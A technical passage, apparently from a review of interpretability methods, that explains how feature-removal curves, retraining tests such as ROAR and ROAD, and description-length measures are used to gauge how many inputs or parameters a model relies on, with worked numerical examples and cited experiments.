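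The smallest fraction of features a model needs depends on the performance target. At a 95% target, model A needs five features and model B needs ten. At 99%, A needs nine, so the two models look almost the same.

The area depends on the number of points measured. With measurements at only 0, 5 and 10 features, A's area would be 0.725, because straight lines between the points cut off the steep rise at the start. B's would still be 0.50. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to rank pixels by optimising an estimate of such areas. Its results improved steadily as the number of points in the estimate rose from 4 to 16, but using 32 added little.

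Unused features also change the area. If the dataset had 90 more columns that neither model used, A's area would be 0.987 and B's 0.95, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.373 to 0.037. The smallest fractions would still differ by a factor of four, at 2% and 8%. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, suspect that the same dilution happens with long texts, where removing most of the words has no effect on the prediction.

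### How the ranking affects the curve

Ranking model A's features at random gives, on average, a straight line with an area of 0.50, because each feature is equally likely to come next. Model B's area is also 0.50, whatever the order. Ranking A's features from least to most important gives an area of 0.127, and it takes all ten features to recover 80% of the variance. A low area can therefore come from a model that relies on many features or from a bad ranking.

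Hama and colleagues prove a similar result for the curve of a single prediction. If the model is additive, the curves for random feature orders average to the straight line between the prediction with no real features and the prediction with all of them. Interactions can move the average off this line. For regression models, Hama and colleagues prefer to measure the area between the curve and the line. In the ten-feature example, this area would be 0.373 for A and 0 for B.

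Features are usually ranked by an importance score. A greedy ranking is slower but takes account of the features already kept. It tries each feature alone and keeps the best, then tries each of the others together with that one, and so on. Ranking ten features this way takes 55 measurements of performance. Ranking every pixel in a 224 by 224 image would take more than a billion, so the method is impractical for single pixels.

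For tabular data, one ranking of the features can be used for the whole dataset. Studies of images and text usually rank the features separately for each input. This can make a model look simpler, because each decision can depend on only a few features even when the model as a whole uses many.

A poor ranking can only raise the number of features a model seems to need, so the smallest fraction found with any ranking is an upper limit on the fraction it needs. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show how loose this limit can be in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They removed pixels from images, most important first, until the predicted class changed. The table gives the average share of the image they had to remove for two classifiers, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt.

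| Ranking method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 31% | 53% |
| RISE | 24% | 44% |
| Ra-NEM | 17% | 21% |

Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank image is gradually changed into the real one. RISE hides random parts of the image and measures the output. Ra-NEM, the researchers' own method, uses a network trained to rank pixels so that the area under the insertion curve is as large as possible. ConvNeXt seems to rely on far more of the image than ResNet50 does when Integrated Gradients ranks the pixels, but the gap shrinks from 22 percentage points to 4 with Ra-NEM. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from the ranking method.

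Edin and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for the best and worst orders. Trying every order is feasible only for short texts, since even ten words have 3,628,800 orders. For longer texts they use beam search, which builds several of the most promising orders at once. Beam search with five orders at a time took about a minute on a hundred-word text for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters.

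Edin and colleagues scored each order of removing words by the average fall in the model's output as words disappeared. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They see this as a flaw because they want to judge explanations, and a perfect explanation of one model can score worse than a mediocre explanation of another. But a score used to measure simplicity should differ between models. In one of their examples, two linear models have four features each, and the features are ranked correctly for both. The model with coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.90, while the one with 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.75 because it relies more evenly on its features.

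They recommend using entropy to measure how many features a model relies on. But entropy depends on the method used to calculate feature importance, as the gap between feature ablation and LIME showed. Their own score has a different weakness as a measure of simplicity, because they don't divide by the total fall in the output. A limit of 0.3 could mean that the model relies on many words, or that its output stays high even when every word is removed.

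### What replaces a removed feature

Each way of ablating a feature gives a different curve.

The simplest replacement for a hidden feature is a constant such as zero. *BEExAI* uses zero in its benchmark because it tends to bring a neural network's output close to zero. Zero is the mean of a standardised feature, but it may be an absurd value for a raw one. In the apartment formula, setting the floor area to zero prices a one-bathroom apartment at $90,000, whereas using an average floor area of 1,000 square feet prices it at $1,090,000. *BEExAI* can also copy values from a row with the opposite label or from the most distant row in the data, and it calls for more research on the effect of these choices.

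The mean is a safer default for tables, but an average can still carry information. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) divided images into segments and filled each removed segment with its own mean colour. This hid less from the classifier than using one solid colour for all of them, and it hid even less when the segments were smaller, because their colours are more uniform.

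One can also draw a random value from the feature's column. The draw varies as much as the real value and is unrelated to it, so each replaced feature causes twice as much squared error as it does with the mean:

share recovered = 1 − 2 × (share of the variance removed)

In the ten-feature example, A now needs three features to recover 80% and B needs nine. A's area falls to 0.746 and B's falls to 0. Averaging the output over many draws gives the same result as using the mean if the model is linear, but not if it squares a feature, because the average of the squares differs from the square of the average.

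A conditional draw picks a value that is plausible given the features that remain. If an apartment has five bathrooms, its floor area comes from other apartments with about five bathrooms. This requires a model of how the features are related. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) approximates conditional draws by training a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions when features are missing.

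Conditional draws also change what the curve measures. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and both features are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. Keeping only x₂ and setting x₁ to its mean recovers none of the output variance. But if x₁ is drawn conditional on x₂, the average output is 0.9·x₂, which recovers 0.9² = 81%. So x₂ alone passes the 80% target even though the model never uses it. I think this is the right result for someone deciding which data to stop collecting, since they could estimate x₁ from x₂. It's misleading for someone who wants to know which features the model relies on.

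### Keeping features and deleting them

The performance-by-fraction curve tests whether the most important features are sufficient, meaning that the model performs well with only those features. A deletion curve, made by removing these features first, tests whether they are necessary, meaning that the model performs badly without them.

For an additive model with independent features, the deletion curve adds nothing new. Model A's deletion curve falls from 1 to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and its area is 0.127, which is 1 − 0.873. (Terminology varies. In the formula that Møller and colleagues give for deletion, the least important features go first. DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues compiled their review, points out in its online catalogue that this is equivalent to adding the most important features first.)

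The two curves can disagree when features are copies of each other or interact. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical copies of one signal with a mean of zero, and the model answers yes when x₁ + x₂ > 0. Setting one copy to zero doesn't change the model's answers, because the remaining copy has the same sign as the original sum. Neither copy is necessary, since either is sufficient on its own.

In the product x₁·x₂, with independent features that have a mean of zero, the situation is reversed. Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero for every input, so one feature alone recovers nothing. Both features are necessary, and neither is sufficient. (If both features had a mean and variance of 1, one alone would recover a third of the variance.)

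The table compares these cases with a sum of two independent features. Performance runs from 0 with no features to 1 with both.

| Model | With 0, 1, 2 features kept | Area | With 0, 1, 2 features deleted | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, yes if x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Sum of two independent features | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
| Product of two independent features | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

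The model with copies relies on fewer features than the sum according to the curve for keeping features, but on more according to the deletion curve, because its performance drops later as features are deleted. A hospital that wants to save money on measurements needs the curve for keeping features, which shows that one measurement is enough, while an engineer worried about a broken sensor needs the deletion curve, which shows that losing either sensor does no harm.

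Edin and colleagues found the same pattern in two toy models with four yes-or-no features. One model needs either feature of a pair, and the other needs both. The score for each order of deleting features is the average fall in output. Scores range from 0.325 to 0.6 for the "either" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "both" model, so even the worst order for the "both" model scores higher than the best order for the "either" model.

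Hama and colleagues describe a more extreme disagreement for images. An attacker can often change a classification by altering a few well-chosen pixels, so a deletion test that replaces pixels with those from the attacker's image shows that the classification depends on only a few pixels. An insertion test that starts from a blurred image may show that the same classification depends on many. They conclude that both results are correct because the tests measure different things.

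Interactions can mislead a greedy ranking too. Take the model x₁·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ + 0.5·x₄, with independent standardised features. The output variance is 1.5, and the product contributes 1 of that. A greedy ranking starts with x₃ and x₄, because neither x₁ nor x₂ helps by itself. The shares of variance recovered with zero to four features are then 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.33 and 1, so the model seems to need all four features to reach 80%. Starting with x₁ and x₂ instead gives 0, 0, 0.67, 0.83 and 1, so three features are enough, and the area under the curve rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

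No single order is best at every size in this example, because the best single feature is x₃ or x₄ but the best pair is x₁ and x₂. Møller and colleagues show that the order with the largest area gives the best set of every size if each best set contains the smaller best sets. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models. Edin and colleagues may have met the same difficulty in practice. On one dataset of news articles, beam search had to follow 1,000 orders at once before its results settled, compared with five on their other datasets. They suspect that several words had to be removed together before the prediction changed.

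### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the model's training data. If performance falls, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar input. The same problem arises in tabular data when features are correlated, as in the partial dependence example of small apartments with five bathrooms.

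Two models that make the same predictions on all real data can have very different curves. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are identical copies in all real data. One model outputs x₁, and another outputs 11x₁ − 10x₂, so their predictions are the same for every real input. If we keep x₁ and set x₂ to its mean of zero, the first model still recovers all of its performance, but the second outputs 11x₁. The second model's squared error is then 100 times the variance of the correct output, so the share recovered is −99.

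There is evidence that unnatural inputs also affect real curves. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) removed random pixels for comparison and concluded that lost information and unnatural inputs both contribute to the fall in performance. In *F-Fidelity* (2024), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues found that a common removal score sometimes rated completely random rankings above rankings that matched the known correct answer.

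In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured where on the curve the altered images are least like the training data. They compared the model's internal response to each altered image with its response to the most similar training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal, because deletion starts from a real photograph and the score accumulates early. These results are a problem for measuring simplicity, because the smallest fraction of features depends on the part of the curve where only a few remain.

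One response to the objection is to choose more natural replacements for the removed features, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends. But a natural replacement may still carry the information that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the removed background, it paints more snow, and the model's performance barely changes.

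Among the eleven existing replacements tested, those that hid information better made the images stranger. The model often predicted some class confidently even when an image consisted entirely of the replacement. The paper's own replacement is an image optimised so that the model's last layer receives only zeros. It gave a better compromise between hiding information and avoiding strange images, but a separate one must be made for each model.

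Another response is to train the model with some features missing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) hid words during the final stage of training a language model called RoBERTa. Performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that texts with hidden words were no longer unusual for the model. This works well if the developer plans for it, because then the model people use is the same one researchers test.

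Zheng and colleagues apply the idea to finished models. They train a copy of the model further on inputs with random parts missing. When they test the copy, they never remove a larger share of an input than was missing in training. They also prove that, with a good ranking of the features, the resulting score has flat stretches whose length shows how many features matter. However, the score describes the copy, which may rely on different features from the original.

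Another option is to accept the strange inputs. The function 11x₁ − 10x₂ depends heavily on both features, so its predictions would be far off if one sensor failed. The curve is therefore informative if features can go missing in use. Otherwise, a curve from mean replacement on strongly correlated features shows little about how the model behaves in practice. The objection to mean replacement is weaker for nearly independent features, because a row with a few average values is then an ordinary row.

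### How much the choices matter in experiments

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used 20 measures, including insertion and deletion, to evaluate 17 methods of finding important inputs. A method's rank often varied greatly between measures with the same purpose.

Picard and colleagues then tested the effect of the replacement alone. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 ranking methods, with the same ResNet50 model and over 2,000 images, and the order of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. They also proved that this can happen with a linear model. Suppose the model computes x₁ + 5x₂, and an input has x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₁ matters more. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to a feature instead changes the output by an average of 0.5 for x₁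 and 2.5 for x₂, so x₂ matters more.

The order of the methods was much more stable in the insertion test. Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because they think the highest score mainly goes to whichever ranking gets the model away from strange images fastest.

Møller and colleagues found less disagreement in October 2026. They subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area for ConvNeXt, using three replacements.

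| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but Ra-NEM's score is 44% lower with blur than with zero. These results don't contradict those of Picard and colleagues, who compared many more methods and replacements. Ra-NEM also had the advantage of being trained with the same three kinds of replacement. Both experiments compare rankings on a fixed model, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons between models. But if the replacement alone can lower a score by 44%, comparing the areas of two models from different studies would be unwise.

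Such studies still use different procedures. In their main results, Møller and colleagues use zero as the replacement for deletion and blur for insertion. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour for both, with 100 steps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) used one procedure to recalculate every score in its comparisons, because scores change with the images, the choice of output, the replacement, the preprocessing and the number of points on the curve.

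Even with a shared procedure, the area under the curve can hide differences in shape. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compared a new ranking method with an older one called Occlusion. Occlusion's insertion curve was higher until about 20% of the pixels were inserted and again after about 60%, while the new method's was higher in between. The new method had the larger area, but Occlusion would give a better estimate of how well the model does with a tenth of the image.

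In models that read DNA, *Position* (2026) found clear differences between ranking methods after masking or restoring only the 20 to 50 positions each method ranked highest. An area computed over the whole sequence shrinks such differences, just as the 90 unused columns shrank the gap between models A and B.

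## What changes when the model is retrained on fewer features?

The curves in the previous section keep the trained model fixed and change its inputs. A retrained curve instead uses a new model for each point, trained only on the features that remain. The new model has never had the missing features, so unnatural inputs are no longer a problem. But the curve shows how much usable information the remaining features hold, not what the original model relied on.

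### A model that ignores a duplicate

Suppose a dataset has three standardised features. The second is an exact copy of the first, and the third is independent of both. The correct output is 2x₁ + x₃, and a trained model computes this, ignoring x₂. The variance of its output is 4 + 1 = 5. The table shows the share of this variance that the fixed model and a model retrained on the remaining features recover as features are removed, starting with those most important to the original model.

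| Features left | Fixed model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.20 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.80 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

The fixed model loses 80% of its performance without x₁, but a new model trained on the other two features loses none, because it learns 2x₂ + x₃, which has the same outputs as the original model with all three features.

The original model affects the right-hand column only by determining the order in which features are removed. Any other model with the same feature ranking would have the same retrained curve, however complicated it was, so the curve is a poor measure of one model's simplicity. It is the right curve for a clinic that wants to know which measurements it can stop taking and is willing to train a new model.

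The two curves don't always differ. If one keeps the most important features instead of removing them, both models recover 80% from x₁ alone and 100% from x₁ and x₃.

### Random subsets

A feature-dropping curve uses a random subset of the features at each subset size, so it doesn't require ranking them. Guan (2021) wrote a version for Yellowbrick, a Python library for plotting machine learning results. The idea comes from research on decoding brain signals, where it is usually called a "neuron dropping curve".

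By default, the tool tries five sizes between 10% and 100% of the features. For the eight apartment features, these round up to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8. At each size, it splits the data into three parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other two. Unless the user sets a random seed, the tool picks a new random subset of features for each model. Each point on the curve then averages over only three subsets, so the curve can be noisy.

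A steep rise in a feature-dropping curve indicates redundant data, which is different from what it means on a performance-by-fraction curve. If one of 100 features holds all the information, five random features include it 5% of the time, and the average curve is a straight line. If 50 of the 100 are copies of that feature, five random features include at least one copy 97% of the time, so the curve rises steeply. A model trained on all 100 features might still spread its weight over all 50 copies.

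### Recursive elimination

Recursive elimination trains a model, drops the least important feature, retrains on the rest, and recalculates the importances before dropping the next one. Recalculating matters when features overlap.

In the earlier example, five features had importances of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and adding a copy of the top feature left each copy with 0.125. If the features are ranked once and removed from the bottom, both copies go before the features with 0.20 and 0.15. Those two account for 35% of the output variance if the original five features are independent. Recursive elimination also drops the features with 0.05 and 0.10 first, and then one of the copies. After retraining, the remaining copy has an importance of 0.50, so it stays. The last two features are then that copy and the feature with 0.20, which together account for 70% of the variance.

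### A growing penalty

One can also make a model drop features during training by penalising its coefficients. For linear models, the best-known method is the lasso, which minimises

½ × mean squared error + λ × sum of the absolute coefficients

As λ grows, more coefficients become exactly zero, which gives a path of ever smaller models. If the features are independent and standardised, each coefficient moves toward zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. Coefficients of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 become 2, 1, 0 and 0 at λ = 1.

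The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain nonzero, so the path understates how well a few features can predict the output. Without noise, the two-feature model in this example explains 77% of the variance. Refitting the same two features without a penalty restores their coefficients to 3 and 2 and raises the variance explained to 91%.

In *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, Murphy and Bassett (2022) took a similar approach for neural networks using LassoNet, which penalises each input feature. They compared it with their own method, which limits how many bits of information the network receives about each feature and tightens the limit during a single training run.

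On bike rental records with 12 features, a few bits gave most of the full performance, and most of those bits were about the hour of the day. With two bits, the network could distinguish commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and could partly separate hot weather from cold. LassoNet improved only once it had several whole features. Counting features hides this difference, since a model that distinguishes only three times of day gets the same count for that feature as one that uses all 24 hours. On intensive-care records with 17 features and mouse protein measurements with 77, however, good predictions needed information from many features at once.

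### ROAR

Recursive elimination on the pixels of a 224 by 224 image would take about 50,000 rounds of training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrained at only a few points. They designed their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), to judge methods of ranking pixels.

For each ranking method, the researchers replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour. They then trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured accuracy on the altered test images. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall quickly as more of them are replaced. The experiment used three photograph datasets, ImageNet (many kinds of object), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). With 18 ranking methods, five levels of removal and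 five runs of each on all three datasets, the design required 1,350 training runs.

In the random baseline, a network that was 76.68% accurate on complete ImageNet images fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were removed. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Hooker and colleagues infer that a small subset of the features is enough for the decision. That is true of the new networks, but the original network classified almost none of these images correctly.

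Removing the inputs that Integrated Gradients and two other common methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing inputs at random, on every dataset and at every level of removal. These methods also did no better than a simple edge detector that ignores the model. SmoothGrad, which averages the importances from 15 noisy versions of an image, did not improve on them. Two similar methods, one averaging the squared importances and the other taking their variance, did much better than random removal.

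Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features. Four of them contained a signal, and all 16 contained noise from one shared source. In their view, the worst possible ranking removes the 12 features without signal first. When they removed features in this order, accuracy held until all 12 were gone if they retrained the model, but fell much earlier if they didn't. They consider the early fall an error of testing without retraining. But a linear model can use the 12 features to cancel noise in the other four, so the original model probably relied on them. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four alone.

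They acknowledge that retraining can mislead when the learning algorithm discards features, as the lasso does, because the new model might use a feature that the original model discarded. They therefore advise hiding all discarded features before retraining. In the three-feature example, hiding x₂ would make the two columns identical.

### Why a sensible ranking can lose to a random one

One reason is that features which count against a prediction can also be informative. ROAR removes the most important features first, so those with large negative values stay in the image longest. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that a new network can learn the right answer from them. They repeated the test on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels, and again all the ranking methods did worse than random. When they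 instead retrained on only the top 10% of pixels, Integrated Gradients consistently did best of the three methods they compared.

Another reason is redundancy. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." A new model trained with "great" hidden can still learn from "liked", even if the original model never used that word. The paper's remedy is to recalculate the importances after each round of hiding words and retraining, which resembles recursive elimination. On medical notes about diabetes, one ranking method beat random removal only with this change.

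Neighbouring pixels in an image are largely redundant, so the arrangement of the removed pixels matters as well as their number. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained the model.

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
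| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of removal uses any knowledge of the model. When 90% of the pixels are removed, scattering the removed pixels rather than clumping them raises the retrained networks' accuracy from 5% to 62%. A "fraction of features kept" therefore means little for images unless the report also describes how the pixels are arranged. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps, which makes the removed pixels clump together and can't add information about the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

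A better score needn't mean a more truthful ranking. Suppose the correct answer is x₁, and x₂ is unrelated to it. One model relies on x₁ and another on x₂. For the second model, a truthful ranking removes x₂, and retraining on x₁ then gives perfect accuracy, which counts as a bad score. A ranking that always puts x₁ first gets a better score, although it ignores the models.

The gaps left by removed pixels can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good ranking puts first removes the object, but a new network can still use the position of the gap. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks were trained only on maps of which pixels a ranking had selected,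 without their colours. With one of the rankings, the network was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The same problem occurs with text. Madsen and colleagues point out that if a ranking hides "bad" in negative reviews, a review that still shows "bad" is probably positive.

### Successors to ROAR

Rong and colleagues made the gaps harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They call their test ROAD, for "remove and debias". When they filled the gaps with a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated orderings of eight ranking methods (a rank correlation of −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also meant that retraining made little difference to the ordering, so they dropped retraining, which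 cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. But clumped pixels still score better on ROAD. When Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps, the ROAD score improved in 78 of 81 comparisons.

EVAL-X, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes as a variation on ROAR, trains a stand-in model on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. The gaps are random during training, so their shape doesn't help the model predict the answer.

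Cai and colleagues keep the original network and retrain only its last layer on the most important pixels. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. It also seems more useful for measuring what one model relies on, because the layers that process the image don't change. On ImageNet, the ranking method Integrated Gradients worked for a ResNet50 network but was barely distinguishable from random for SwinT, a network with a different design. Madsen and colleagues had similarly found that no ranking method was consistently best across eight text datasets and two types of model.

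*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers retraining one of the more defensible tests of a ranking, because it controls for unnatural inputs. But Madsen and colleagues concede that retraining tests a model's architecture rather than one trained instance of it. Dembinsky and colleagues add that it measures how informative the selected features are on average, rather than whether the explanation of a particular prediction is right. Both objections are stronger when the goal is to measure the simplicity of a single trained model.

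### Accurate classifiers from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested fixed and retrained networks on the same small sets of pixels. They started with a complete CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. For comparison, they kept a random 5%.

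| Network and pixels | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Original network, random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network, random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy on the selected pixels, and on average they were slightly more confident than on the full images. By the smallest-fraction measure, they need at most a twentieth of their inputs. But the selected pixels look like scattered dots, and four people asked to classify 100 of these images were right only 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people classify about 94% of the full images correctly.

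Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, because new networks could also learn from those pixels.

The accuracy of the new networks may overstate how strong those patterns are. The original network also selected the pixels in the test images, and it saw the complete images when it did, so its selection could reveal its answer, just as the gaps did for Rong and colleagues. Carter and colleagues selected pixels to support the predicted class rather than the true one, but a new network might still learn to recover that prediction from the selection. A random selection can't reveal the answer this way, so the 50% accuracy reached with random pixels is firmer evidence, and it is still five times the rate of guessing.

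The comparison with people also needs care, because the new networks trained on thousands of these sparse images and the people had no practice. Other networks trained only on full images are more comparable to the people. When Carter and colleagues gave them pixels that one ResNet18 had selected, a second ResNet18 was 25.8% accurate, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. So even a network with the same design and training data classified most of these images wrongly. Yet in all six pairings the researchers tried, new networks of one design could learn from pixels that a network of another design had selected.

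Results on ImageNet were similar. The Inception v3 network needed, on average, 9% of an image to be at least 90% confident. New networks trained on a selected 10% of the pixels were 71.4% accurate, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images.

These experiments show that a model with few inputs can still be hard to understand. The two-feature apartment model is easy to follow partly because "bathrooms" and "square feet" mean something to the reader, and partly because a short formula combines them. A single pixel has no such meaning, and the network that combines the 51 pixels is as complicated as before. The selected pixels also change from image to image, so a reader who studied one set would have to start again with the next.

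### When few inputs signal a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in a dataset but may fail elsewhere. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had placed a ruler beside a mark when they already suspected cancer, so the pattern held in the test data too. In Carter and colleagues' own ImageNet experiments, the pixels that were enough for a model to predict "pizza" were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

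Using few inputs doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned a shortcut. A model that prices apartments may use only floor area and the number of bathrooms because both affect the price. Using few inputs is more suspicious when the task should need more, as when a network recognises an animal from the edge of a photograph.

Retraining helps show whether the shortcut is in the data. If a new model does well with only the suspicious inputs, training another network on the same dataset is unlikely to fix the problem. Madsen and colleagues' text experiments include a test of this kind. Some of their tasks use pairs of texts, and they hid words in only one text of each pair. Performance can stay high even when every word in that text is hidden, because the other text may reveal the answer.

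Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When Less Is More*, reduced the information in images instead of the number of pixels. They trained a second network to simplify each image as far as possible while a classifier could still learn from it. In one test, they drew horizontal or vertical stripes over CIFAR-10 photographs, and the classifier had to identify the stripes' direction. The simplified images kept only the tips of the vertical stripes, which were enough to tell the two directions apart. A person can see at once what the classifier uses, which is harder with 51 scattered pixels.

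Some evidence links relying on very few pixels to worse predictions. Carter and colleagues found that the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a confident prediction was larger, on average, for images the network classified correctly than for those it got wrong. When they trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing from each image, the networks needed more pixels for a confident prediction. ResNet20's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary test images but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones. Training with missing pixels may have helped in other ways, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to the network using more pixels.

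## How is simplicity measured in large neural networks?

A neural network's parameter count is the same before and after training, so it can't show whether the network has found a general rule or memorized its examples. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out that memorizing may take a large fraction of the weights, while a general solution may need only a few. They also cite an experiment in which adjusting 200 numbers adapted RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to a new task with about 90% of the full model's performance.

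Researchers measure the simplicity of a large network by how short a description of it could be, how many of its internal parts one task requires, or how much computation it takes to compute a single learned feature.

### Two-part codes

Sending a colleague 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits at one bit per answer. If 900 of the answers are yes, and you both know that yes has a probability of 90%, you can agree on a code that uses fewer bits for yes than for no. An answer with probability p then takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is about 0.15 for a yes and 3.3 for a no, or about 469 bits in all.

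But your colleague also needs the number 0.9. Sending the model first and then the data, coded with the help of the model, is called a two-part code:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data using it. A more complicated model is justified only if it saves at least as many bits on the data as it adds to the model's description.

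The number 0.9 doesn't need many digits. Five bits can distinguish 32 values between 0 and 1, and rounding to the nearest of these adds at most about 2 bits to the encoded length of the 1,000 answers. Using ten bits would therefore add 5 bits to the number and save less than 2 on the answers. With four times as much data, it is worth halving the spacing, which takes one more bit. In general, a number estimated from n examples should be stored with about ½ log₂ n bits, which is 5 bits for n = 1,000.

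For a model with d parameters, this gives the classical formula

total length ≈ n × loss + (d/2) × log n

where loss is the average cost of one example given the model. The formula charges for every parameter, needed or not. At n = 1,000, the 433-parameter network described earlier costs about 2,160 bits even when it computes the apartment formula, whose three numbers would cost about 15.

Another way to measure simplicity is to write the network down as briefly as possible and count the bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for small networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and predict the next. The description lists the units and connections and writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.02234 takes more bits than a weight of 0.1, even though it is smaller, because it is written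 as 1117/50,000 rather than 1/10.

An evolutionary search started from networks that already solved each task perfectly and modified them to minimise the loss plus a penalty. The penalty was either the network's description length, the sum of its absolute weights (as in the lasso) or the sum of its squared weights. Each table cell gives the final network's description length and how far its loss on test sequences was from the theoretical optimum.

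| Task | Starting network | Penalty on description length | Penalty on absolute weights | Penalty on squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching two kinds of brackets | 579 bits | 327 bits, 2.0% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% |
| Nested sums | 967 bits | 431 bits, −0.4% | 1,268 bits, 1.0% | 1,200 bits, 1.4% |
| A fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |

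Only the penalty on description length shortened the networks' descriptions, and it kept the networks close to optimal. Abudy and colleagues also argue against relying on sparsity alone, because a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight and still have only one nonzero weight.

Ordinary training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, so it can't minimise this kind of description length. For networks with millions of parameters, researchers need an estimate that doesn't require finding the shortest code.

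### The local learning coefficient

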